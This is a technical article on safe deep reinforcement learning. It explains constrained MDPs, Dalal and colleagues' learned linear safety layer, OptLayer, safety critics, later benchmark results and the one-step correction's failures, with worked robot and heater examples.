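# Safety layers and safety Q-functions in deep reinforcement learning

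## Constraints in reinforcement learning and two ways to enforce them

Safety layers and safety Q-functions are two techniques for keeping a reinforcement learning system away from dangerous actions. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Its errors are harmless in a simulator, but some can break a real machine such as a robot arm or a gas turbine.

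A safety layer is a final step that replaces an agent's dangerous action with a nearby one that a model predicts to be safe. A safety Q-function, or safety critic, is a learned estimate of whether an action will lead to failure, used to block, replace or penalise actions. Both techniques usually rely on a model or estimate learned from data, which can be wrong, so the main question about either is how much of its safety claim still holds when there are errors.

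### States, actions and Q-functions

For example, a wheeled robot might be driving straight at a wall with a charging post just in front of it. The robot's state consists of its distance to the wall, $x$, in metres, and its speed, $v$, in metres per second. Once a second it picks an action, which is an acceleration $a$ between −1 (full braking) and +1. It earns a reward for reaching the post. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes partly at random. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

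The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ (at most one) for every step of delay. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ picks there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The learner can therefore learn after each step by moving its estimate of the left side a little towards the right side. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does this using the action with the highest estimated value in $s'$ as $a'$.

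Deep reinforcement learning stores these estimates in neural networks instead of a table. Actor-critic training uses two networks. The critic learns the Q-function by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and the actor, or policy, shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. If the critic's training data include no encounters with the wall, nothing steers the actor away from it.

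### Three meanings of "safe"

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has one or more costs alongside the reward, each with a limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and defines the goal as maximising the expected return $J(\pi)$ while keeping the expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ at or below a limit $d$. For the robot, the cost could be 1 for every second in contact with the wall.

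That is only one way to state a safety requirement. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven. Three of them matter most for safety layers and safety critics:

- Expected cost below a limit: $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$, usually with a discount.
- Probability of failure below a limit: $\Pr[\text{any } s_t \text{ is unsafe}] \le \delta$.
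- A state-wise constraint: $c(s_t,a_t) \le w$ at every time step, with probability one.

Suppose an episode (one run from start to finish) lasts 100 seconds. The three limits are an average of one second of contact per episode, a 5% chance of any contact, and no contact ever.

| Behaviour | Average contact | Chance of contact | Limits it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushes the wall for 1 s in every episode | 1 s | 100% | expected cost only |
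| Scrapes it for 80 s in 2 episodes out of 100 | 1.6 s | 2% | failure probability only |
| Scrapes it for 10 s in 2 episodes out of 100 | 0.2 s | 2% | expected cost and failure probability |
| Never touches it | 0 s | 0% | all three |

The policy in the first row satisfies its CMDP and hits the wall every single time.

An inequality in the survey by Wachi and colleagues links the first two meanings: the probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. An engineer who wants to keep the chance of contact to at most 5% can therefore require an average of at most 0.05 seconds of contact. This limit is stricter, so it also rules out the policy in the third row, whose chance of contact is only 2%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitable choice of cost makes the cumulative constraint imply the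 probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent. They do coincide when a failure ends the episode and has a cost of 1 with no discount, because the cost can then occur only once.

A small experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that a policy can meet a limit on average and still exceed it in many individual episodes. The agent chooses repeatedly between "left", which brings both reward and damage, and "right", which brings neither. Under a limit of $c$ on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$. For a limit of 5, this probability is 5/6, which implies that about a third of episodes end with more than 5 units of damage. The policy that must keep damage within the same limit with probability one goes left five times and then right, so it always incurs exactly 5 units.

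Many physical limits are state-wise. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. The paper also distinguishes safety after convergence, which applies the constraint only to the final policy, from safety during training, which applies it to every intermediate policy as well. An agent that learns on real hardware needs safety during training.

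### Harmless now, unavoidable later

If the robot is 3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, no action can make it hit the wall within the next second. Coasting leaves it 1 metre away, and full acceleration leaves it half a metre away. But if the robot is 1 metre from the wall at the same speed, it cannot avoid hitting it, because it needs $v^2/2 = 2$ metres to stop under full braking.

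The robot can still stop from any state with $x \ge v^2/2$, and if it brakes fully it never leaves that set of states. This makes the set control-invariant: some policy can keep the system inside it for ever. The safe action set of a state holds the actions after which some policy can still keep the constraints for ever. At 3 metres and 2 metres per second, an acceleration $a$ leads to a distance of $1 - a/2$ and a speed of $2 + a$, so a safe action has to satisfy

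$$\frac{(2+a)^2}{2} \le 1 - \frac{a}{2},$$

which holds only for $a$ below about −0.44. The robot may brake at anything from 0.44 to 1. Any milder action dooms it while it is still 3 metres from the wall. If the floor is wet and the next state partly random, the definition has to cover bad luck as well: *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) counts an action as unsafe if it has any non-zero probability of leading to a violation.

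In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) call a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that damage will never occur from there. They call a state "critical" if it is not supercritical but at least one available action causes damage or leads to a supercritical state. The robot is in a supercritical state at 1 metre and a critical state at 3 metres.

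Hans and colleagues used a simplified gas turbine as their test case, in which more fuel gives more power but also a humming that can wreck the machine. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, and the controller can change the fuel by only 0.05 per step. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 1, their formulas give a reward of about 3.6, three times what the optimal policy earns on average, so an agent that judged states by their current reward would steer toward this state. Yet even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from there, the humming climbs to 1.8, 3.1, 4.9, 7.3 and 10.3, and on the fifth step the reward falls below −1, the level they treat as damage.

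For most real machines, nobody can write down the largest control-invariant set. A common substitute is the set of states from which a trusted backup policy keeps the system safe. The size of this set depends on the backup policy. If the robot's backup policy brakes at only half strength, it needs $v^2$ metres to stop. At 2 metres per second, the set then excludes every state with less than 4 metres of stopping room, including states where full braking would easily stop the robot in time. The Reinforcement Learning Backup Shield, the method of *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), combines several backup policies and trains an additional one to enlarge the set.

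### Why a penalty does not keep training safe

A simpler idea is to subtract a large number from the reward whenever the robot hits the wall. For example, suppose a Q-learner that stores its values in a table can brake, coast or accelerate. All values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and the crash penalty is 100. The robot coasts from 3 metres to 1 metre, brakes too late and crashes. The update lowers the value of braking at 1 metre to −10 but doesn't change the value of coasting at 3 metres.

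On the next run, the doomed state still has a value of zero, because Q-learning values a state by its best action and the robot has tried only one of the three. The state's value drops to −10 only after the robot has crashed with all three actions. On the fourth approach, which also ends in a crash, the value of coasting at 3 metres drops for the first time, from zero to about −1.

Neural networks generalise between similar states, which can reduce the number of crashes but cannot eliminate them. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) note that the agent has to violate the constraints "enough times for the negative effect to propagate" through its value estimates. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) raise the same problem with random exploration, where the agent has to visit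 an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable.

A second difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target near an obstacle, over 15,000 episodes, with collision penalties of 20, 100, 200 and 1,000. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because its best strategy was to rush at the target and a collision merely started a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less but stayed near its starting pose and ignored the targets. The two middle settings earned similar rewards, but one caused twice as many collisions as the other. A team working on real hardware would have to find the right penalty by trial and error.

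Another problem with a penalty is that the agent will generally avoid bad states, but its operator doesn't know how likely they remain. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) raised this objection in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They added that for a chemical plant, it seems inappropriate to weigh the cost of an explosion against the plant's yield when human lives are at stake.

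Lagrangian methods for CMDPs remove some of the guesswork by tuning the penalty during training. Kushwaha and colleagues give the usual rule, $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost and $\alpha$ is a step size. The weight rises when the measured cost $J_c(\pi)$ exceeds the limit $d$, which happens only after the robot has hit the wall.

### Two mechanisms and their origins

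Safety layers and safety critics can both intervene between the policy's choice and the machine, but they differ in how far ahead they look. A safety layer uses a model of the next step to predict how the proposed action will change the constrained quantity, such as the distance to a wall. If the prediction breaks the limit, the layer substitutes the closest action that stays within it. Suppose a robot is 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second. A layer that checks only whether the robot will touch the wall in the next second allows every action, even with a perfect model. A safety critic can do better because the Bellman equation carries the crash signal back to the action that made the crash inevitable, but the critic has to learn this from crashes.

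The critic is the older of the two. Geibel and Wysotzki, extending a paper that Geibel published in 2001, defined risk as the probability of entering an error state and learned it as a second Q-function alongside the usual one. After each step the estimate of risk moves towards

$$c + \bar{Q}(s',a^*),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise, and $a^*$ is the action the agent prefers in the next state. The cost arises at most once per episode and carries no discount, so its expected sum is exactly the probability of failure. To choose actions, the algorithm multiplies the ordinary Q-value by a weight and subtracts the risk. The weight starts at zero, which yields the most cautious policy, and rises until the risk in some state passes a threshold set by the user.

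Geibel and Wysotzki tested their algorithm on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them error states along two edges, where 21% of moves did not go in the chosen direction. With the risk threshold at 0.13, the policy that ignored risk scored 0.46 and left two cells above the threshold. The most cautious policy scored 0.442. Their algorithm found a policy between these two, with all 25 non-error cells under the threshold. The algorithm had no guarantee of convergence in this setting. A variant that uses discounted risk does converge for a fixed weight, but discounted risk can understate the true risk and never overstate it.

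Hans and colleagues added the idea of a fallback. Their safety function estimates the lowest reward that will ever occur if the agent takes an action and then hands over to a backup policy. They derived that backup policy from an altered Bellman equation, which tracks the worst future reward instead of the sum:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[\, r,\; \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a') \,\right]$$

On the turbine, exploration caused no damage with either a hand-written backup policy or one learned from 324 recorded transitions. The learned policy was less safe than it could have been, so the safety function rejected actions earlier than necessary and the agent explored less.

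OptLayer came from robotics and is the direct forerunner of the learned safety layer. At every step it solves a small quadratic program to find the permitted action closest to the one the neural network proposes. For a six-joint industrial arm, Pham and colleagues used 36 constraints on the joints, generated from the manufacturer's description files, and 20 on collisions, for which they built the shapes of the robot's links by hand. The simulated arm had no collisions in 7,000 training episodes. None of these constraints came from training data, so the result depends on the engineers describing the robot and its surroundings correctly.

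In 2018 Dalal and colleagues replaced the hand-written constraints with a model learned from logged data, so the layer's safety depended on the model's accuracy. They acknowledged that keeping every state within its limits might be intractable in general, since some actions have long-term effects, and restricted their claim to physical systems where a correction in one or a few steps is enough. To handle long-term effects, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) returned to the safety critic in *Learning to be Safe*, this time as a neural network. They trained it to predict failure in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and then used it to screen actions on a new task.

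## The safety layer: correcting each action with a learned linear model

Dalal and colleagues designed their safety layer for machines such as data-centre cooling units and robots, whose sensors continuously report the quantities that must stay within limits. They call these quantities safety signals; examples include temperature, joint angle and distance to an obstacle. These signals change smoothly, so a simple model can often predict the next reading. Operators also tend to have logs of past operation, from which the model can learn before the reinforcement learning agent controls the machine.

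Many methods for learning safely from logs require knowledge of the policy that produced them, because an action's consequences may appear many steps later and depend on what the policy did in between. Nobody can write down that policy for a plant that human operators and old control software have run for years. The safety layer doesn't need it, because it learns from individual steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.

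### Predicting the next reading

Let $c(s)$ be the current reading of a safety signal and $C$ its upper limit. The model predicts the next reading as

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)\cdot a.$$

Here $g(s)$ is the output of a neural network that takes the state and returns one number for each component of the action. Each number is a sensitivity, meaning the amount by which the signal rises for each unit of that component. The sensitivities can vary with the state in complicated ways, but in any given state the prediction is a straight-line function of the action. Training adjusts the network to minimise the squared prediction error over the logged steps:

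$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \big(c(s') - c(s) - g(s)\cdot a\big)^2$$

Each safety signal has its own network. Dalal and colleagues found that a single hidden layer of 10 neurons was enough in their experiments. They trained the networks before reinforcement learning began and found no benefit in continuing to train them afterwards.

The formula has no term for changes that happen regardless of the action, so when the action is zero, the model always predicts that the signal will stay the same. This works for a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly, but a spaceship keeps drifting with its engines off. No choice of $g$ can represent that drift, so some other part of the design has to compensate for the error.

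### Deriving the correction

Suppose the policy proposes an action $a$. The layer looks for the closest action $b$ whose predicted signal stays within the limit:

$$\min_b \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert b - a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + g\cdot b \le C$$

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It is convex, so the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions identify its solution. These conditions attach a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the constraint and require, along with the constraint itself, that

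$$b - a + \lambda g = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\,(c + g\cdot b - C) = 0.$$

The first condition means that the correction runs along $g$, the direction in which the signal changes fastest. The second means that either $\lambda$ is zero or the new action lies on the limit.

If the proposed action already meets the limit, then $\lambda = 0$ and $b = a$, so the layer changes nothing. Otherwise $b$ lies on the limit, and substituting $b = a - \lambda g$ into $c + g\cdot b = C$ gives $c + g\cdot a - \lambda\,(g\cdot g) = C$. Solving for $\lambda$ and combining the two cases yields

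$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g\cdot a + c - C}{g\cdot g}\right), \qquad a^* = a - \lambda g.$$

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. Dalal and colleagues implemented the whole layer in three lines of code.

For example, suppose a tank has two heaters and the action is the change in each heater's power. On a scale where the tank fails above 1, the temperature is 0.8, and the operator has set $C$ to 0.9 to leave some room. The network's output is $g = (0.2, 0.1)$, and the policy proposes $(1, 1)$. The predicted temperature is $0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1$, which is 0.2 too high. Since $g\cdot g = 0.05$, the multiplier is $0.2/0.05 = 4$, and the corrected action is

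$$(1,1) - 4\,(0.2, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.6).$$

The predicted temperature is now $0.8 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.9$, exactly the limit. The layer cuts the first heater twice as much as the second because the first has twice the effect on the temperature. Reducing both heaters equally, to one third, would also meet the limit, but that action is slightly further from the proposal (a distance of 0.94 instead of 0.89).

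The corrected action puts the predicted temperature exactly at the limit, so if the prediction is too low, the true temperature will exceed the limit. Suppose the network had learned sensitivities of $(0.1, 0.05)$, half the true values. It would predict a temperature of 0.95 for the proposal, and the layer would correct the action only to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The tank would then reach 1.0, which uses up the operator's entire margin. If the network had instead learned twice the true values, the layer would cut the action to $(0, 0.5)$ and the temperature would reach only 0.85, which is safe but reduces performance more than necessary.

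With several safety signals, the layer computes a $\lambda$ for each and applies only the correction with the largest $\lambda$. The derivation assumes that at most one constraint is active (has a positive multiplier) at the solution. Dalal and colleagues considered this reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, since only one obstacle is nearest at a time, and they saw no problems near corners. They suggested merging signals that do interact, for instance by training one network on the smaller of two wall distances. They tried this only on their simplest task and got similar results.

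An earlier experiment used a more flexible network that takes both the state and the action as inputs. It corrected actions successfully, but the closest safe action had no formula, so the layer had to search for it by gradient descent at every step, with a penalty weight to tune for each constraint. The search could end in a local minimum, and it needed careful step sizes because the signal was much more sensitive to some components of the action than to others. The linear model is less accurate, but it allows an exact solution to the simplified problem. The formula for that solution is also differentiable almost everywhere, so gradients can pass through the layer during training.

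Later methods use the same formula with different constraints. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives its constraint from the requirement that a learned Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of how far the system is from its target, keeps falling at a set rate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a linear approximation of a learned safety critic around the proposed action. All three methods compute the projection exactly, so any difference in safety must come from what the constraint represents and how accurate it is.

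### OptLayer: written constraints and a full solver

OptLayer minimises the same distance, but it can enforce many hand-written constraints at once. In Pham and colleagues' system, the action is the change in each joint's angle over the next 0.1 seconds, so limits on joint position and speed translate directly into limits on the action. Torque limits take more work because they require the robot's equations of motion, but are also linear in the action once the state is known.

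The collision constraints are more interesting because they include some foresight. Let $d$ be the distance between a part of the robot and an obstacle. Once $d$ falls below an outer threshold $d_M$, OptLayer requires

$$\dot d \ \ge\ -\xi\,\frac{d - d_m}{d_M - d_m},$$

where $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes, $d_m$ is an inner security distance and $\xi$ is the maximum approach speed at the outer threshold. Suppose $\xi$ is 0.5 metres per second and the thresholds are 25 and 5 centimetres. At 15 centimetres, the arm may approach at no more than 0.25 metres per second. At 5 centimetres it may not approach at all, and any closer than that it has to back away. When Pham and colleagues moved an obstacle towards the real arm, the arm retreated.

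OptLayer solves its quadratic program with an interior-point method, which solves a sequence of linear systems to approach the solution. The programs typically converged in about five iterations, but the team fixed the number at ten so that it could process many programs in parallel. This added 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond simulation step. The closed form is faster. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured 0.8 milliseconds per decision with a linear safety layer and 0.5 without one, though on different hardware and tasks.

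A full solver is worth the extra time when constraints interact, including the machine's own limits. Suppose each heater in the tank can change by at most 1 in either direction, the temperature has overshot to 1.2, and the policy proposes $(1,1)$. The closed form returns $(-1.4, -0.2)$, which the first heater cannot carry out. Limiting its change to −1 gives a predicted temperature of 0.98, above the limit of 0.9. A solver that includes the heater limits would return $(-1,-1)$, which lowers the prediction to exactly 0.9.

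As a middle way, Dalal and colleagues noted that if at most $m$ constraints can be active together, a program can try every combination of $m$ and keep the best feasible result. This is practical only for small problems: OptLayer's 56 constraints on the industrial arm already give 27,720 combinations of three. The same difficulty arises in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where each additional step of a simulated backup manoeuvre adds constraints. No closed form is available there, so the method uses a solver that gradients can pass through.

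In 2018, Dalal and colleagues objected that such solvers needed a lot of computation and were hard to implement. That objection is now much weaker. *CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that supports gradients and runs on graphics processors, and tests it on batches of up to 16,384 quadratic programs. The solver was up to 4.26 times as fast as an existing one running on eight processor cores.

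The more lasting difference is where the constraints come from. Pham and colleagues acknowledged that constraints are difficult to write when the dynamics are uncertain, and that even a correct one may depend on a camera to locate the obstacle. With well-described constraints, a real arm learned to reach a fixed target next to a cake and never touched the cake in six hours of training. An engineer using the learned layer still has to choose the signals and limits, and only the signals' sensitivities to the action are learned from data.

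### Four tasks with no violations

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which the agent controlled a ball or a spaceship. An episode ended immediately if the ball left its region or the spaceship's bow touched a wall. In every task, the layer used a tighter limit than the one that ended the episode.

| Task | What the agent controls | True boundary | Gap left by the tighter limit | Time limit |
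|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-1D | velocity along a line | the interval from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 30 s |
| Ball-3D | velocity in three dimensions | a cube with sides from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 30 s |
| Spaceship-Corridor | thrust in two directions | two parallel walls, 1 apart | 0.05 | 15 s |
| Spaceship-Arena | thrust in two directions | four walls in a diamond | 0.05 | 45 s |

In the Ball tasks, the agent follows a target that jumps to a new random location every two seconds, and its observations of the target's position are noisy. The reward is 1 at the target and falls to zero at a distance of about 0.3. In the Spaceship tasks, the agent earns 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target and nothing otherwise.

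For each task, the team recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions to train the sensitivity networks. The agent then learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution. The team compared DDPG alone, DDPG with the layer, and DDPG with reward shaping, which penalized the agent for coming within a certain margin of the boundary. The penalty was 1 in the Ball tasks and 1,000 in the Spaceship tasks, and the team tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23. They repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

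The safety layer had no violations on any task with any seed, whereas with reward shaping a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every margin. The best margin differed between tasks, and the number of violations did not consistently rise or fall as the margin grew, so an engineer could not have predicted which margin to choose.

The layer also improved the reward. In the Ball tasks, reward shaping helped DDPG, but the layer led to higher returns and much faster learning. In the Spaceship tasks, DDPG alone never found a reasonable policy and reward shaping made it worse, whereas DDPG with the layer learned quickly. The likely reason is that a crash ends the episode. A ship that explores at random usually hits a wall and returns to the start before it finds the target. With the layer steering it away from the walls, the ship can keep exploring until it reaches the target and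 gets its first reward to learn from. The benefit would probably be smaller in a task where crashes did not cut exploration short.

### Conditions behind the zero

One condition is the gap between the layer's limit and the limit used to count violations. In the Ball tasks, the layer was set to keep the ball between 0.1 and 0.9, but only leaving the region from 0 to 1 counted as a violation. A prediction error could therefore push the ball past the layer's limit without appearing in the results. Dalal and colleagues stated that they considered state-wise constraints achievable despite inertia only with reasonable slack in the limits. The agent also had little reason to push the ball toward the boundary, because the target always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8.

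The slack matters because the layer checks only the next reading, unlike the safeguard in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), which projects actions onto the safe action set. In the Spaceship tasks, where momentum carries the ship for several steps, the 0.05 gap gave the layer a few steps to start braking before the bow reached a wall.

The count of zero violations also excludes the random data used for pre-training. Those 1,000 episodes ran without the layer, which did not exist yet, and each ended when it reached the time limit or broke a constraint. Reward shaping had no pre-training phase, so its total includes every violation its agent made while learning about the walls. Dalal and colleagues argued that in a real plant, an early shutdown with a conservative backup controller would serve the same purpose as ending the episode. That is plausible for a cooling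 system with an emergency mode, but a robot without a backup would collide with objects while collecting its random data.

The count comes from evaluation episodes, one after each training episode. Dalal and colleagues also wrote that terminations never occurred with the layer, but an operator would want counts from both training and evaluation, since exploration during training can produce actions that the policy would not choose in an evaluation.

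In one variant of the pre-training data, Dalal and colleagues drew a single random action for each episode and repeated it at every step, instead of drawing a new action each time. The networks then predicted the safety signal more accurately, but the resulting safety layer performed worse. They concluded that how exploratory the data is matters more than a low validation error.

In the tank example, this can happen if the operators always changed both heaters by the same amount. The logs would then determine only the sum of the two sensitivities, 0.3. A network that learned $(0, 0.3)$ would predict every logged step perfectly, although the true values are $(0.2, 0.1)$. When the policy proposed $(1,1)$, the layer would correct it to $(1, 0.33)$ and predict a temperature of 0.9, but the tank would reach 1.03, past the point of failure. Because the layer changes actions, its model must also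 be accurate for actions that nobody took, and prediction error on the same logs does not measure that.

The experiments used purely random actions, but the method was motivated by the possibility of learning from the logs of existing plants. In a well-run plant, those logs record sensible and highly correlated choices made by people or software. Dalal and colleagues left testing the layer on more typical industrial data to future research.

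### Results on other tasks

Other groups have since tested the layer on tasks its inventors did not choose, and two of these comparisons were fairly favourable. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review with its own experiments, combined the layer with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. This led to far fewer violations than PPO alone. However, a simple penalty near the boundary did equally well, so reward shaping does not always fail as it did in the 2018 experiments.

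*safe-control-gym* (2021) compared PPO plus a safety layer with two controllers that started from a rough physical model and improved it with data. After training, all three satisfied the constraints about equally well, but the safety layer needed many more training examples because it had to learn from experience what the rough model gave the other two at the start.

Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test on six simulated tasks. They replaced continuous safety signals with a binary cost, 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, because designing a good distance signal requires knowledge of the task that is not always available. The table shows the percentage of unsafe steps with the safety layer and with TD3, a successor to DDPG, without any safety method.

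| Task | Final policy, TD3 alone | Final policy, safety layer | During training, TD3 alone | During training, safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 62.6 | 8.0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.9 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Navigation around hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 5.8 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
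| Driving | 3.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

The layer reduced violations by the end of training on every task, though barely on the navigation task, and did not eliminate them on any. Zhang and colleagues blamed errors in the linear approximation and the one-step correction, which ignores later risks. Their choice of signal probably contributed to both problems. A distance shrinks as the robot approaches a hazard, but a binary cost stays at 0 until the robot reaches the hazard, so it gives the layer no warning. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the method performs with the smooth signals for which Dalal and colleagues designed it, but they show how much its original success depended on such signals.

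The robot's dynamics also matter. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), PPO with the layer failed to reduce violations during training, which the paper attributes to strongly nonlinear dynamics that the linear model could not capture. The paper also notes that the layer cannot guarantee that there is an action that would lower the cost. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports a significant increase in costs on complex robots such as the four-legged Ant for the same reason. The layer failed to learn safe policies on most of the benchmark's tasks, though it did well on one in which the robot has to defend an area.

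There is only modest evidence that a more flexible model reduces the linear model's errors. Quint, Howell and colleagues compared a linear model with a nonlinear network that takes both the state and the action as inputs in *Safe Online Exploration with Nonlinear Constraints*. They tested both on three simulated robots with binary costs, using actions from a policy trained without regard to safety. The linear model detected 74%, 69% and 74% of violations, and the nonlinear one detected 76%, 70% and 80%. The nonlinear model also missed most of the violations that the linear model missed, so linearity in the action can explain only a small part of the error in this setting.

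The difference was larger when Quint and colleagues skipped pre-training and let each layer learn alongside the policy. With the linear layer, the agent tended to become too cautious partway through training, and sometimes the layer prevented it from taking any useful action. This agent had far fewer violations than the agent without a layer, but they suspected this was partly because it was hardly moving.

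## Where the one-step correction fails

The benchmark results mix several causes of failure, which a few small calculations can separate. Momentum, weak actuators and interacting constraints can each make the correction fail even if the model predicts the next reading perfectly. Model errors are a further cause.

### Momentum

Suppose the robot from the wall example now chooses an acceleration $a$ every 0.1 seconds. It is moving towards the wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. One step later, its distance to the wall will be

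$$x' = x - 0.2 - 0.005\,a.$$

If the layer uses this exact formula, including the drift of 0.2 metres that Dalal and colleagues' model leaves out, it first intervenes when the robot is 0.2 metres from the wall, because coasting keeps $x'$ above zero until then. Even if the robot brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at 1.9 metres per second.

The correction itself can also fail, because the formula for $\lambda$ divides by the square of $g$, which is small. If the safety signal is minus the distance, so that it rises as the robot approaches the wall, then $g$ is only 0.005. At 0.15 metres from the wall, coasting would overshoot by 0.05 metres, so $\lambda = 0.05/0.005^2 = 2{,}000$ and the corrected acceleration is −10, ten times what the brakes can deliver. Tiny errors in $g$ also have large effects. If the network estimated $g$ as −0.001, the formula would return an acceleration of +50,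 and the robot would accelerate toward the wall at full power.

Control engineers describe this problem using the relative degree, which *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) defines in discrete time as the number of steps before the action affects the constrained quantity. Many simulators update the position using the old speed, so an acceleration changes the position only on the second step. A constraint on position then has relative degree two, so $g$ is exactly zero and $\lambda$ is undefined.

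A small gap between the layer's limit and the wall helps only at low speed. With this robot's brakes, the gap of 0.05 that Dalal and colleagues used for their spaceship would let the robot stop in time only at speeds up to about 0.3 metres per second. A gap of 2 metres would be enough in the example, but the robot could never reach a charging post near the wall.

### Predicting several steps

An obvious fix is to look more than one step ahead. In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) learn a one-step model, linearize it around the current state and apply it repeatedly to predict several steps. Their layer then changes the first action as little as possible while still leaving a safe sequence of later actions.

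In their example, a car travels at a speed of 0.9 under a limit of 1. Each step changes the speed by 0.1 times the acceleration, plus a disturbance of at most 0.01, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 1. In the worst case, the limits for the next two steps are

$$0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 \le 1.$$

A one-step layer would use only the first constraint and allow $a_0 = 0.9$. If the car cannot brake, so that $a_1 \ge 0$, the second constraint lowers $a_0$ to 0.8.

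Over ten simulated tasks, this method had on average 73% fewer violations during training than a version that used a learned safety critic instead. The results varied widely, from 6 violations against the critic version's 2,389 on one task to 286 against 137 on another. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the method did worse on some tasks because of its linear approximation and failures beyond the prediction horizon. Because the comparison was with a learned critic, not a one-step layer, the 73% figure doesn't isolate the benefit of looking ahead.

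The robot at 2 metres per second takes 2 seconds to stop, so a layer would need to predict 20 steps to cover the whole stop, and errors accumulate over those steps. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) bounds the deviation by the one-step error, including noise, times a factor that depends on how strongly the dynamics amplify small differences. For instance, if each step amplifies earlier errors by 10%, a new error of 1 centimetre at each step can add up to 57 centimetres after 20 steps.

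### Barrier functions and Lyapunov layers

A control barrier function avoids the long prediction by putting the foresight into the constraint. It is a function $B$ of the state that is at least zero in safe states. A common discrete-time version, which *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes, requires every action to satisfy

$$B(s') \ge (1-\eta)\,B(s),$$

where $\eta$ is greater than zero and at most one. $B$ can then shrink by at most the fraction $\eta$ per step, so it never becomes negative. With $\eta = 1$, the condition only requires the next state to be safe, which is the one-step layer's check.

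If $B$ is the distance to the wall, the action still has almost no effect on the next value of $B$. A better choice is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, $B = x - v^2/2$. At 2 metres per second, one unit of acceleration changes the next value of this $B$ by about 0.2, which is about 40 times its effect on the distance. Coasting lowers $B$ by 0.2 per step, and full braking leaves it unchanged. Even with $\eta = 1$, the layer now starts correcting coasting at 2.2 metres from the wall, and at 2.1 metres it brakes at about half strength. The layer can still use the same closed form as before.

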